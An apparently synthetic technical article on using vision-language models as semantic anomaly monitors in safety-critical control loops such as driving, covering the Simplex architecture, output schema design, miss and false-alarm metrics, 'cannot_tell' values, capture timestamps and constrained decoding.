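# Reliability of Model-Generated Structured Outputs in Safety-Critical Control Loops

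## What the model reports and what the safety controller does with it

A control loop measures the state of a machine, computes a command and applies it, usually many times a second. The loop is safety-critical if its failure could kill or injure someone or do serious damage. Researchers have begun to add a general-purpose AI model to such loops as a monitor. The model receives the camera image and answers a fixed list of questions about it, such as whether the road is wet or anything in the scene is unusual. A simpler program then uses the answers to slow the machine, stop it or tighten its limits. The fixed format lets that program read the answers without interpreting prose, but the answers can still be false, and most of the difficulty of the subject comes from that.

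### The parts of the loop

In this example, a car with a front camera as its sensor is travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h). The normal controller turns camera images and the measured speed into steering and braking commands 20 times a second. Every 2 seconds, the monitoring model returns a new record, its filled-in list of answers. The safety controller combines the record with its own measurements of speed and distance, then either passes on the normal command or replaces it. The actuators (brakes, throttle and steering motor) carry out the command they receive. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes the safety controller as a filter that takes in a desired command and outputs an actual command, which should differ from the desired one only where safety requires it.

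The monitoring model is typically a vision-language model, which takes an image and a written instruction and generates text. So that a program can use the output, the developer supplies a schema that specifies the fields, their types and the values each may take. In *VLM-CASE*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) built a driving system in which the model answers every 2 seconds and the controller runs at 20 Hz. Their prompt requires one object in JSON, a common text format for named fields, with labels for road surface, weather, time of day and artificial lighting. They ask for labels rather than numbers because they think such models judge categories more reliably than precise quantities.

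The example car uses this schema:

| Field | Allowed values |
|---|---|
| scene_status | normal, unusual, cannot_tell |
| road_surface | dry, wet, snow |
| visibility | good, reduced, poor |
| captured_at | the time at which the camera took the frame |

The scene status is the flag for an unusual input. The value "cannot_tell" and the capture time also matter to the interface. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) argues that an interface of this kind has to define much more than an output format, including units, how long a value holds, where it came from, and what happens to ambiguous observations.

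The capture time matters because the car covers 40 m between records. If the model takes 1 second to answer, a record is 1 second old when it arrives and 3 seconds old just before the next one replaces it. By then the car is 60 m past the point where the camera took the picture. *Large Language Models in the Loop* (Du and Chan, 2026) describes a general scheme in which the last values stay in force between calls and when a call fails.

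### Inputs that mislead a working system

An unusual, or "out-of-distribution", input is one unlike those the system was designed or trained for, such as an elephant on the road. A harder kind is the semantic anomaly, in which familiar parts combine in a misleading way. *Semantic Anomaly Detection with Large Language Models* (Elhafsi, Sinha and colleagues, 2023) takes its two standard cases from Tesla cars: phantom braking for a picture of a stop sign on a roadside billboard, and an autopilot disengaging behind a truck that carried inactive traffic lights. The object detector made no clear mistake in either case, because the stop sign and the traffic lights were in the images.

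Elhafsi and colleagues rebuilt such scenes in CARLA, a driving simulator, with a car that followed simple rules for signs and lights. Every staged anomaly made the car stop somewhere unsafe, such as the middle of an intersection or a freeway. A conventional detector that tracks the object detector's uncertainty caught 30% of the anomalies, and another that measures visual distance from normal footage caught 48%. A monitor built on text-davinci-003, a language model long since superseded, caught 92%. But the language model caught only 9% of the object detector's own errors, while the uncertainty method caught 80%, so a semantic monitor can supplement ordinary fault detection but not replace it.

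An unusual scene is also not necessarily dangerous. Adejumo, Ankalkope and colleagues (2026) point out in *Action-Conditioned VLM Monitoring for Autonomous Vehicle Semantic Anomalies* that a car can behave properly or improperly in the same unusual scene, and they label the car's action instead of the scene.

### The Simplex arrangement

The Simplex architecture is the usual way to get safe behaviour from a component that nobody can verify. Sha explains the idea with a sorting example in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*. Suppose engineers have verified a slow sorting program but cannot verify a fast one. They let the fast program run, while a small verified program prevents it from adding, deleting or changing items and checks that the result is in order. If the check fails or the fast program overruns its time, the slow program does the sorting,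 so the output is always correct and usually quick.

Steering and braking commands are harder to handle because there may be no way to check whether a given command is correct. Sha proposes checking whether the trusted controller could still recover from the state the command would lead to. If it could, the system accepts the unverified command. The Boeing 777 follows this pattern. Its sophisticated normal flight controller should stay within the stability envelope of a secondary controller whose control laws come from the older 747.

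*A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) separates admissible states, which currently break no safety rule, from recoverable states, from which the trusted controller can keep the system safe even with its inertia. A car about to hit a wall is in an admissible state until it touches the wall. For the example car, the boundary of the recoverable states depends on the braking distance, v²/2a, where v is the speed and a is the deceleration. If deceleration is 8 m/s² on dry asphalt and 2 m/s² on snow (round figures, for illustration), the car needs 25 m to stop on asphalt and 100 m on snow. With a stationary obstacle 60 m ahead, it is therefore recoverable on asphalt but not on snow.

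The boundary therefore depends on the road surface, which is a field in the record. Simplex permits an unverified controller, but its guarantee requires a verified fallback and verified switching logic. *Causal Scene Narration* (2026) stays close to this division, with a model driving in CARLA and a rule-based planner ready to take over. A monitoring model's record instead feeds the switching logic, so an unverified answer enters a part of the system that the guarantee requires to be verified. The potential harm depends on what the safety controller allows the record to change.

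### Three degrees of authority

With *advising* authority, the record goes to a log, an operator or another component and changes no command by itself. *Vision and Language* (2026) tested vision-language representations in three driving case studies and concluded that a hazard flag works best as a conservative "screening layer" rather than a standalone detector.

If the flag has authority to *trigger a fallback*, it can move the machine into a prepared safe manoeuvre. *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues, 2024) describes such a system, called AESOP. A fast detector on an onboard computer compares each observation with stored normal ones, 20 times a second. When something looks unfamiliar, a slower language model chooses between carrying on and one of several recovery manoeuvres. While it does so, the planner follows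 only paths that keep both options available for the longest time the model is assumed to need. The language model therefore chooses only among options that the planner has already found feasible.

A record with authority to *set limits* changes the safety envelope, the set of actions that the safety controller permits. VLM-CASE converts the four labels into two numbers, one for tyre grip and one for how well the car can perceive the road ahead, and derives the envelope from them. *Semantically Adaptive Control Barrier Functions with Vision-Language Models for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) similarly uses a caution score to adjust how conservatively a safety filter treats a robot's approach to a person.

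The harm a false record can do depends on how the safety controller uses it. If the flag can only trigger a fallback, a false "normal" leaves the car about as safe as it was without the monitor, provided that every other check still runs. A false "unusual" causes a needless manoeuvre, which is risky on a busy road. But if the record sets limits, a false "dry" on snow can leave the car worse off than having no model at all, because the safety controller then allows 25 m for a stop that takes 100 m. Yang and colleagues have a good reason to accept dependence on the model, because limits strict enough for ice would severely restrict driving on dry asphalt. A designer could let the record only tighten limits, but the starting limits would then have to suit snow, which would remove most of the benefit.

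### A valid record that is false

Suppose the car is on a dry motorway and passes a billboard with a stop sign on it. The model returns:

```
{
  "scene_status": "normal",
  "road_surface": "dry",
  "visibility": "good",
  "captured_at": "14:03:22.0"
}
```

This record is schema-valid because it has all four fields, with the right types and allowed values. It is not content-correct, because the scene status is "normal" and should be "unusual". Constrained decoding would not prevent this error, since it only blocks output that would break the schema, and "normal" is a permitted value.

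The record arrives at 14:03:23. The safety controller parses it, finds nothing missing, computes an age of 1 second and leaves the normal controller in charge. The normal controller has detected a stop sign and commands braking. The safety controller finds that braking would leave the car in a recoverable state with respect to the road ahead, so it passes the command. At 4 m/s² the car stops after 5 seconds and 50 m, in a live motorway lane with traffic behind it. Two or three more records arrive while the car is braking, and any of them could raise the flag, but the same model is processing nearly the same image and may well repeat its error.

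In *Visual Grounding in Zero-Shot Vision-Language Control* (2026), an answer that the program cannot parse triggers a fail-safe "slow" action, which the researchers log separately so that the model gets no credit for it. A timestamp similarly exposes a late record. A false value causes more trouble than a broken answer because the safety controller cannot detect it, so Du and Chan class it as a corrupted measurement that the loop accepts, not as a lost message.

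The billboard case also occurred in a test described in *Vision Foundation Model Embedding-Based Semantic Anomaly Detection* (2025), which prompted GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to adhere strictly to a given output structure. GPT-4o classified a billboard stop sign as normal, with the explanation that it was an important safety reminder. For another image, of a vehicle carrying a traffic light, it correctly returned "anomaly" but attributed this to the vehicle's misalignment, which would have misled anyone who relied on the explanation.

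### Counting misses and false alarms

A miss is an unusual input that the monitor does not flag. A false alarm is a normal input that it does. Here are invented counts for 1,000 records from the example car, a little over half an hour of driving:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scene unusual | 16 | 4 (misses) | 20 |
| Scene normal | 49 (false alarms) | 931 | 980 |

Sensitivity, also called recall or the true positive rate, is the share of unusual scenes that the monitor flags, which is 16/20, or 0.80. Specificity is the share of normal scenes that it does not flag, which is 931/980, or 0.95. Balanced accuracy is the mean of the two, 0.875. Plain accuracy is misleading here because this monitor gets 94.7% of records right, while one that always answers "normal" gets 98%, with a balanced accuracy of only 0.5. Even with a specificity of 0.95, this monitor raises a false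 alarm about every 40 seconds. The table should also include the "cannot_tell" answers, because dropping them makes a monitor look better than it is.

Adejumo and colleagues compared two monitors on 235 generated driving clips. A clip counted as positive if the car acted wrongly for the scene. Their two-stage monitor had a sensitivity of 0.773 and a specificity of 0.880, compared with 0.536 and 0.928 for a simpler monitor. This gives balanced accuracies of 0.83 and 0.73. The rates imply 110 positive clips and 125 negative ones, so the two-stage monitor detected 26 more positive clips but raised 6 more false alarms.

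How experimenters count hits and false alarms can matter as much as the rates they report. Elhafsi and colleagues report a sensitivity of 92% and a specificity of 78%, but they score a hit if the monitor raises an alert at any time while the anomaly is in view, and they count false alarms at every time step. At two observations a second, an anomaly visible for 5 seconds gives the monitor ten chances to score a hit. Averaging the two figures into one balanced accuracy would mix a rate per anomaly with a rate per time step.

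The two errors are also not equally serious. Hobbs and colleagues contrast lift doors, where failing to detect a person is the serious failure, with the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System on F-16 fighters, which pulls the aircraft up when it is about to hit the ground. One pilot said that a single false pull-up would probably make pilots switch that system off, which would leave them without its protection.

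### Simulation and deployment

That F-16 system is in service, and in May 2016 it recovered a jet whose student pilot had passed out in a high-g turn. The system compares a predicted flight path with a terrain map and uses no vision-language model, so it is evidence for the switching side of the loop but not for the record the model reports.

Most evidence for the record comes from simulators. Elhafsi, Sinha, Yang and their colleagues all ran their driving experiments in CARLA, and Adejumo and colleagues used generated video clips. Elhafsi and colleagues also simulated a pick-and-place task for a robot arm, in which their monitor flagged 86% of confusing objects and 16% of harmless ones. Physical tests have been smaller. Sinha and colleagues flew real quadrotors as well as simulated ones, and the caution-score filter ran on a small wheeled robot during a staged encounter with a person. There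 is even less evidence for process plants. Du and Chan mention language models generating control logic for industrial controllers, but that is design work, not monitoring of a running plant.

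## Designing a record that can flag an unusual input

The example car's schema has a field for an unusual scene, but nothing in the schema yet helps the model fill in that field correctly. The designer still has to decide how many questions to ask, what kinds of answer to allow, what order the model should answer in, and which fields the model should not fill in. The evidence on these choices is uneven because most of the experiments changed several things at once.

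### How the approach began

The approach goes back to the 2023 experiments of Elhafsi and colleagues. Their language model accepted only text, so they turned each camera image into words. Twice a second, an object detector searched the image for entries from a vocabulary that paired objects with settings, such as "near the road" or "on the bridge". The resulting list went into a prompt with a worked example, in which a pedestrian carries a bright green balloon that the car might mistake for a green light. For each object, the model answered four questions: whether the object is common to see while driving, whether it can influence the car, whether the car can drive safely near it, and whether it could cause an unsafe manoeuvre. The model then classified each object, and finally the whole scene, as normal or anomalous.

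The monitor's overall detection rate was 92%, but its performance varied widely between scenes. It caught all the strange objects, such as an elephant or a boat, 94% of the billboard stop signs, and 84% of the traffic lights on trucks. However, it raised false alarms on 46% of observations in ordinary drives past working traffic lights, compared with 9% for ordinary stop signs.

Most of these errors came from the detector's descriptions. When the researchers replaced them with correct ones from the simulator, the same language model caught every anomaly, and its false-alarm rate fell from 22% to 8%. In one case the detector had labelled a real stop sign "image of a stop sign on a billboard", a mistake that a text-only model cannot discover. Ambiguous phrases also caused errors. The model flagged "house on the sidewalk" because it took the phrase to mean a house standing on the pavement.

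The language model also made its own mistakes. It once passed a correctly described billboard as normal because the car "should be able to recognize and obey stop signs". Manually reordering the list of objects reversed that verdict, as well as a false alarm about a building by the road. These two selected examples show that the order of the list can change the answer even though the objects have no natural order, but they don't measure how often this happens.

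The manipulation test raised a different problem, because the monitor's flags did not predict failure. A simulated robot arm had to put coloured blocks into bowls while an extra object lay on the table, sometimes a lookalike such as a spatula with a square purple head. The model described each object's shape and colour, compared them with those of the blocks and bowls, and answered yes or no on whether the robot might confuse the object with one of them. Its answers mostly agreed with human judgement, but in the 250 episodes with a lookalike, the monitor flagged 113 of the 136 failures (83%) and 103 of the 114 successes (90%). The prompt had asked for any similarity "just in case", so the flags indicated similarity. A safety controller needs a flag that indicates whether the robot is about to fail.

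### One flag or several fields

A record can be as small as one word. Runwal, Gajare and colleagues (2026) tested a detector with one-word outputs on video in *A Semantic Observer Layer for Autonomous Vehicles*. Cosmos-Reason1-7B, an NVIDIA vision-language model for robots, receives five frames taken one second apart and answers "Normal" or "Anomaly". A new window starts every 2 seconds. In the proposed system, an "Anomaly" answer transfers control of the car to a separate fail-safe controller. The researchers left out a severity score because they preferred to proceed incrementally, but they expect severity to matter later, when a controller has to choose how to respond.

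A single-word answer is also faster to generate because it uses fewer tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Even "Classification: Anomaly" takes four to seven tokens. Without explanations, an answer took about half a second on a high-end desktop graphics card.

The detection results were much weaker. On clips from a British hazard-perception practice site, the best configuration found 51 of 66 hazards (77%) but also flagged 84 of 180 normal windows (47%), for a balanced accuracy of 0.65. A version compressed to the 4-bit NF4 format found only 7 of the 66 hazards, a drop that a format check alone would not have detected. Its plain accuracy still rose from 60% to 69% because it rarely flagged anything.

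Runwal and colleagues set two targets for such a monitor: at least 80% of its alarms should be genuine, and it should detect at least 90% of hazards. They count the first target as met, at 82.8%, but that figure comes from a separate test on still images of road damage. In that test, 79% of the images showed damage, and the monitor found less than half of it. In the video test, only 38% of alarms were genuine, and the monitor missed both targets. The researchers say the monitor must not serve as the only safety layer.

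One word also cannot distinguish between scenes that need opposite responses, which is the main argument for using several descriptive fields. A vehicle should carry on past a picture of a stop sign but stop for a fire hose across the lane, and both are anomalies.

*Can VLMs Unlock Semantic Anomaly Detection?* (Brusnicki, Pop et al., 2025) describes the most detailed schema of that kind, used in SAVANT, a system for single images from a car's front camera. The schema divides a scene into four layers, adapted from a six-layer model of urban traffic. The researchers dropped the digital information layer because the available datasets lack it, and the temporary changes layer because vision-language models had handled time poorly in earlier experiments.

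SAVANT works in two phases. In the description phase the model answers four separate queries about the image, one per layer. In the evaluation phase it receives the image again together with all four descriptions and judges whether the scene is anomalous. The supplement to *Can VLMs Unlock Semantic Anomaly Detection?* prints the field names:

| Layer | Description fields | Evaluation fields |
|---|---|---|
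| Street | topology, geometry, surface, lane_markings | street_layer_analysis, street_layer_anomaly |
| Infrastructure | traffic_lights, traffic_signs, traffic_cones, traffic_barriers, construction_sites | infrastructure_layer_analysis, infrastructure_layer_anomaly |
| Movable objects | vehicles, pedestrians, others | movable_objects_layer_analysis, movable_objects_layer_anomaly |
| Environment | weather, visibility, lighting | environmental_layer_analysis, environmental_layer_anomaly |
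| Whole scene | (none) | is_anomaly, explanation |

The fields ending in "anomaly" hold true or false, visibility has four allowed values, and the rest hold text. The infrastructure query mentions signs on billboards, traffic lights carried by vehicles, and the moon as a false traffic light. Including these well-known cases is sensible engineering, but success on them is weak evidence of success on anomalies that nobody thought to list.

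The model writes the overall flag itself, so the schema accepts a record in which all four layer flags are false and is_anomaly is true, or the reverse. Brusnicki and colleagues filter out records that contradict their own rationale, but only when preparing training data.

Ordinary code could compute the flag from the fields instead. The flag would then always agree with the fields, and engineers could test each field separately or change the rule without retraining the model. But false alarms accumulate. If each of four layer flags is wrongly true in 5% of normal scenes, and the errors are independent, a rule that reports an anomaly when any flag is true has a false-alarm rate of 1 − 0.95⁴, or 18.5%. Correlated errors lower the rate, to 5% if all four flags are always wrong together. A simple rule also misses dangerous combinations of ordinary things unless someone has written them into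 it.

Adejumo and colleagues provide a good case for leaving the final comparison to code. Their model first predicts which of four actions the scene requires: continue, slow, stop or wait. It then compares the prediction with what the car did, using a fixed rule that lists the motions compatible with each action. In their billboard example, the model predicts "continue" and the car stops, so the model reports an anomaly. When the predicted action was acceptable, the model applied the rule correctly in 180 of 181 clips, but a few lines of code would have got all 181 right in almost no time.

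### Categories or numbers

Experiments by Adejumo and colleagues give some support to the preference for labels over numbers in VLM-CASE, although they tested numbers that a model reads, not numbers that it writes. The monitor judged 54 of 80 clips correctly when it received the car's motion as a list of speeds and headings. It judged 67 correctly, under the same comparison rule, when software first turned the list into a sentence about a car slowing to a stop.

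A numeric score is useful because an operator can set a threshold on it and move the threshold later. *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Anomaly Detection in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) had models classify each scenario as normal or anomalous and add a confidence score. But the model generates this score just as it generates the classification, so a confidence of 0.9 means a 90% chance of being right only if someone has checked that about nine in ten answers with that score are right.

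The designer chooses which details a record's categories discard. The compatibility rule in the action experiments treats "continue" and "slow" as interchangeable, so it doesn't flag a car that keeps its speed when it should have slowed. Category boundaries work best where the controller's response changes. For the example car, "dry", "wet" and "snow" are useful because they imply different braking distances, but the type of asphalt probably doesn't need a field.

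Each value also needs a definition. The example schema has no value for ice, so the definition of "snow" has to include it. In SAVANT, the visibility value for a slight reduction is "light", which someone reading a log could easily misunderstand. The prompt defines "severe" better, allowing it only if the background or roadside features are not clearly visible. Even with definitions, a model may follow an option's name more than its definition.

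### Description before verdict

A language model generates each token from the image, the prompt and everything it has already generated. Let x be the image, d the description and v the verdict. If the description comes first, the model draws d from p(d | x) and then v from p(v | x, d), so the verdict can use the description. If the verdict comes first, the model draws v from p(v | x), so the description cannot influence the verdict and often serves to justify it. If the model's probabilities were perfectly consistent, any given verdict would be equally likely under either order. Training does not guarantee that consistency, so the order can affect the verdict in practice.

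SAVANT offers the fullest comparison. Its simplest baseline asks for is_anomaly and then an explanation, while the layered versions ask for each layer's analysis before its flag. These are the results for Gemini 2.0 Flash, an older Google model:

| Method | Queries | Recall | Specificity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict from the image | 1 | 0.62 | 0.84 | 0.73 |
| Free description, then verdict from description and image | 2 | 0.66 | 0.88 | 0.77 |
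| Four layers in a single answer | 1 | 0.94 | 0.62 | 0.78 |
| Four layer descriptions, then verdict from the text alone | 5 | 0.92 | 0.62 | 0.77 |
| Four layer descriptions, then verdict from text and image | 5 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| The same, with an optimised evaluation prompt | 5 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.88 |

Brusnicki and colleagues report recall and accuracy. The specificities follow from those two, because half the test images are anomalous.

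A free-form description before the verdict helped only a little. Asking about four layers in a single answer raised recall by 32 points but lowered specificity by 22 points, so much of the effect was a greater readiness to flag anything, as one would expect if more chances to find a problem produce more false alarms. Separating the description from the evaluation and giving the evaluation access to the image produced a larger improvement. Access to the image probably matters because, as the 2023 experiments showed, a verdict based only on text inherits every mistake in the text.

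The gain depends on the model. For the open Qwen2.5-VL models, putting all four layers in a single answer lowered accuracy from 0.75 to 0.69 at 72 billion parameters and from 0.55 to 0.45 at 7 billion. The five-query version raised the largest model's accuracy to 0.80 but lowered that of the smallest (3 billion) from 0.50 to 0.45, which is below chance on a balanced test.

Small differences in the scores may also mean little. The main text of Brusnicki and colleagues' paper describes the image baseline as a bare yes-or-no question, but the supplement gives a longer prompt with a fault-monitor role and four considerations. According to the supplement, optimisation also left the 3-billion-parameter model's evaluation prompt unchanged and added no examples, yet the "optimised" version scores 0.59 and the ordinary one 0.45. The prompt cannot explain that gap, so something else varied between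 the runs.

The labels also deserve some caution. The researchers used Gemini 2.0 Flash within their framework to produce descriptions and verdicts for the images, and two people reviewed and corrected 5,078 of them. Of these images, 60.9% contain anomalies, and the test set is a balanced subset of 1,020. Human review should have removed many errors, but a reviewer who starts from a model's answer may leave borderline cases unchanged, which would favour the same model and framework in the test.

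The best result came from the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model after the researchers trained it on the remaining labelled images to answer only "anomaly" or "normal", with no description. It reached 90.8% recall and 93.8% accuracy, compared with 89.6% and 88.0% for the optimised five-query version. A second trained model, which still described the image before judging it, reached 81.8% recall and 83.7% accuracy. The researchers suspect that it needed longer training because it had to learn both tasks. Describing first therefore looks like a way to get more from a capable model without training it, rather than a rule for all records.

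The trained one-word model has an even larger advantage in speed. It answered in 0.08 seconds, while the five-query version took 17.8 seconds, during which the example car would travel 356 m. The supplement suggests running the fast model continuously and calling the two-phase one for an explanation when something is wrong. The explanation may help an engineer understand the scene, but it comes from a different model, so it cannot show why the fast one raised the flag.

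Balanced test sets also make the alarms look more reliable than they would be in use. The trained model's figures imply a specificity of about 0.968. In the example car's traffic, with 20 unusual scenes in 1,000 records, the trained model would raise about 18 correct alarms and 31 false ones, while the optimised five-query version would raise about 18 correct alarms and 133 false ones.

### Reasoning and the wording of the question

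Adejumo and colleagues come closer to isolating the effect of reasoning before the answer. On their 235 clips, allowing a single-stage monitor to reason first raised accuracy from 0.562 to 0.621. With an added instruction to distinguish physical hazards from pictures of them, accuracy was 0.621 without reasoning and 0.745 with it. Each change seems to increase the benefit of the other, but the researchers chose the instruction's wording from more than 30 versions using the same clips, so they treat the gain as unconfirmed.

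The two-stage order also prevents the outcome from influencing the expectation, because the model has to commit to an expected action before it sees what the car finally does. Some models seem prone to this influence. When InternVL3.5 saw the full clip instead of the early part, its count of correct expectations rose from 22 to 39 out of 72, which suggests that it was inferring the required action from the car's behaviour. The selected Qwen model's count changed by only one clip.

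Reasoning takes time and sometimes exceeds the token limit. With a limit of 8,192 tokens, about 10% of the answers were cut off. On a smaller subset, doubling the limit raised the score from 52 to 58 of 72 clips when incomplete answers counted as errors. One variant of the complete two-stage monitor had a median response time of 46.9 seconds on a data-centre processor. Naming a field "reasoning" also doesn't ensure that the model reasons in it. In SAVANT's published example, that field contains only an introductory phrase, and the analysis follows in other fields.

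Shortening a prompt can be just as risky. In Runwal and colleagues' road-damage test, a long prompt listed types of damage, gave severity thresholds and specified an output structure. Recall was 47.0% with this prompt and 5.7% with a pruned one. A minimal prompt produced no answers the program could parse. The shorter prompts weren't faster either. Because the versions differed in both content and format, it's unclear which part of the long prompt made it perform better.

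Examples in the prompt can also mislead the model. Elhafsi and colleagues noticed that their model often repeated the reasoning in the worked examples instead of analysing the scene, so they left examples out of the manipulation prompt.

None of these experiments swaps two fields or renames one option while changing nothing else. A designer can test field order on the intended model with little effort by keeping the images and definitions fixed, swapping the order of description and verdict, and counting how many verdicts change and in which direction.

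### A "cannot tell" value with a consequence

Sometimes the image doesn't contain the answer, because of glare, spray or a lorry in the way. If the schema has no value for this, constrained decoding forces the model to guess one of the others.

In SAVANT's example record, the image shows workers in a lift repairing traffic signals at an icy junction. The model describes the state of the lights as unclear and the lane markings as hard to see. In the evaluation, however, it can only return true or false for each layer. It reasonably returns true for infrastructure, but a program that reads the flag can't distinguish a faulty traffic light from one the camera couldn't see properly. The description prompts also use "None" for absent objects, so a model may return "None" for a sign hidden by fog.

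A record that includes a value for unusual inputs also needs a rule for handling that value. In their video test, Runwal and colleagues allowed the answer "Unknown" as well as "Normal" and "Anomaly", but they do not specify what the car should do with it or count it separately in their results. A program would then have to treat "Unknown" as either "Normal" or "Anomaly" by default, and that choice could change what the car does.

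Suppose that the example car's monitor faces 20 unusual scenes and flags 14, answers "cannot_tell" for 3 and misses 3. Of 980 normal scenes, it flags 40, answers "cannot_tell" for 40 and passes 900. These invented counts give:

| Treatment of "cannot_tell" | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| As unusual | 0.85 | 0.92 |
| As normal | 0.70 | 0.96 |
| Left out of the count | 0.82 | 0.96 |

The last row doesn't describe a real monitor, because the car has to do something in all 43 of those cases. Treating them all as unusual would add a needless intervention about every 50 seconds, while treating them all as normal would miss three hazards that the monitor had given some warning of.

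A graded rule is usually better than either. A single "cannot_tell" can leave the current command unchanged but prevent the safety controller from relaxing any limit, and a second in a row can slow the car. With a record every 2 seconds and a 1-second delay, the car travels 60 m after the first unclear image before it starts to slow, so a designer who cannot accept that distance has to act on the first record. Whatever the rule, "cannot_tell" must never count as "normal". Engineers should also monitor how often it occurs, because it offers no protection if the model gives it for every difficult image or never gives it.

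### The time of capture

A camera image normally contains no reliable clock, so a model that has to fill in a capture time can only copy it from the prompt or invent it. Either way, the time will probably look valid. If the model writes 14:03:23.0 for a frame from 14:03:22.0, the safety controller underestimates the record's age by a second and the car's movement since the frame was captured by 20 m.

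The program that sends the image should therefore write this field. It gives each frame a number, stores the camera's time with that number, and attaches both to the answer when it arrives. Answers can arrive out of order, so the program uses the number to match each one to its frame. If a design sends several queries for one record, as SAVANT does, they all need the same frame number.

A record based on video needs the times of both its newest and oldest frames. The first shows how old the record is, and the second shows how far back the evidence goes. Five frames taken one second apart span 4 seconds, during which a car moving at 20 m/s travels 80 m, so a hazard that appears only in the oldest frame may already be behind the car.

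### A schema for the example car

In the first version of the example schema, the model wrote both the scene status and the capture time. In the revised version it writes neither:

| Field | Allowed values | Written by | Note |
|---|---|---|---|
| frame_id, captured_at | number and camera time | system | The model never sees or changes them |
| sign_or_signal | none, stop_sign, traffic_light, other, cannot_tell | model | The sign most likely to affect the car |
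| sign_setting | normal_mount, on_vehicle, picture_or_screen, other, not_applicable, cannot_tell | model | Separates a working sign from a picture or cargo |
| object_in_lane | none, ordinary_traffic, other, cannot_tell | model | "Other" includes animals, debris and fire hoses |
| road_surface | dry, wet, snow, cannot_tell | model | "Snow" includes ice; after two "cannot_tell" answers in a row, the controller assumes snow |
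| visibility | good, reduced, poor | model | A view too bad to judge is "poor", so no further value is necessary |
| anything_else_unusual | no, yes, cannot_tell | model | Comes last, after the descriptive fields |
| scene_status | normal, unusual, cannot_tell | code | The flag that the safety controller reads |

The code computes the flag as follows:

```
if sign_setting is on_vehicle, picture_or_screen or other,
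   or object_in_lane is other,
   or anything_else_unusual is yes:
       scene_status = unusual
else if sign_or_signal, sign_setting, object_in_lane
   or anything_else_unusual is cannot_tell:
       scene_status = cannot_tell
else:
       scene_status = normal
```

The record includes an "anything else" field for inputs that no designer would have listed, such as a pedestrian with a green balloon. This field again relies on the model's uncertain judgment, but the other fields no longer depend on that judgment.

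The schema has no free text because it would take too long to generate. SAVANT's trained two-phase model generated 788 tokens in 13.85 seconds, or about 57 a second. At that rate, a model can generate the short fields and little else in 1 second. The schema also has no field for the required action, although that would be the most useful information for the controller. In one variant of the test by Adejumo and colleagues, the monitor detected 65 of 70 needless reactions but only 19 of 40 failures to react to a real hazard. The second result is too weak a basis for telling a car to continue. The schema can also record only one sign. A scene with both a working traffic light and a stop sign on a billboard needs a list, and therefore a longer answer.

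On the motorway with the billboard, the model might now return "stop_sign", "picture_or_screen" and, for anything else unusual, "no". The code sets the scene status to "unusual" because of the second value, even though the model reported nothing else unusual. The safety controller also receives "picture_or_screen", which is more specific than "unusual" alone. If the model instead returns "normal_mount", the record is still schema-valid, but the code sets the status to "normal" and the car brakes in the motorway lane as before.

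## Enforcing the format

Developers have four common ways to get a record that fills in the revised schema's six model-written fields with allowed values:

| Method | What it guarantees | What it costs in time |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction in the prompt | Nothing | A slightly longer prompt |
| Validation with retry | No invalid record gets through, but sometimes no record does | Another full answer after each failure |
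| Constrained decoding | A finished record follows the schema, as far as the software supports that schema | Preparation of the schema, then a check at every token |
| Typed decision model | Every answer is one of the options in the request | Usually one pass through the network, with no text to generate |

None of them makes a value true.

### Asking and checking

A prompt can specify a JSON object, as the one in VLM-CASE does, but the model can still add a sentence before the object or invent a value. In *JSONSchemaBench*, Geng, Cooper and colleagues (2025) tested a Llama model with 1 billion parameters. With two examples in the prompt and no other help, it followed 90% of a set of function-call schemas, 65% of schemas with 10 to 30 fields, and 13% of those with 100 to 500 fields. That model is tiny and old, and a current one should do much better on six short fields, but it could still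 fail.

A program can check each record and send any error back to the model for another attempt. The documentation for Stately, a software library for building agents as state machines, describes three checks: whether the model chose an available event, whether the data match that event's schema, and whether the machine can accept the event in its current state. By default, the library retries twice. The third check can reject answers that a schema would accept. For the example car, a similar check could reject a record that reports no sign but places the sign on a vehicle.

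If each attempt has an independent 10% chance of being invalid, all three attempts fail for one record in 1,000, or about once every 33 minutes. The model generates only 1.11 answers per record on average, but three attempts at 1 second each take 3 seconds, by which time the car has travelled 60 m and the next record is overdue. Failures are also unlikely to be independent if every attempt uses the same image, so a retry in a moving car should use a fresh frame.

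### Constrained decoding step by step

At each step, a language model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Constrained decoding intervenes between that calculation and the choice of a token:

1. Before generation starts, the software compiles the schema into rules that determine what can come next at any point in a record. Some packages do part of this work during generation.
2. At each step it masks every token that cannot continue a valid record, setting its probability to zero.
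3. It renormalises the rest, dividing each remaining probability by their sum so that they add up to 1.
4. It samples a token from the new distribution, adds it to the record and returns to step 2, until the record is complete.

If p(t) is the model's probability for token t, and m(t) is 1 for a permitted token and 0 for any other, the new probability is

p′(t) = m(t)p(t) / Σ m(u)p(u),

where the sum runs over all tokens u.

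Suppose that the model is about to fill in a status field, that each possible answer is a single token, and that the schema allows only "normal" and "anomaly":

| Answer | Without the constraint | With the constraint |
|---|---|---|
| unclear | 0.6 | 0 |
| normal | 0.3 | 0.3/0.4 = 0.75 |
| anomaly | 0.1 | 0.1/0.4 = 0.25 |

Masking raises the probability of "normal" from 0.3 to 0.75 without adding information about the scene. "Normal" is still three times as likely as "anomaly", but the record no longer shows the 0.6 that masking removed. If the software always picks the most likely token, the controller receives "normal" every time.

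Adding "cannot_tell" to the schema helps only if the model uses that exact wording. If the model gives "unclear" a probability of 0.6, the mask removes that probability instead of transferring it to "cannot_tell", even though the two values mean the same thing. The prompt therefore has to list the allowed values even when the software enforces them.

Masking can distort the probabilities further when answers span several tokens. Suppose the schema uses "unusual" instead of "anomaly", with the same probabilities, and the model's vocabulary splits the words into "un" + "usual" and "un" + "clear". The token "un" has a probability of 0.7, and the mask permits it because it could lead to "unusual". Once the model has written "un", the only permitted continuation is "usual". The record therefore contains "unusual" 70% of the time instead of 25%, only because of the spelling. Here the error favours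 the more cautious value, but other names could favour "normal". Values with distinct first tokens, or one-token codes, avoid the problem.

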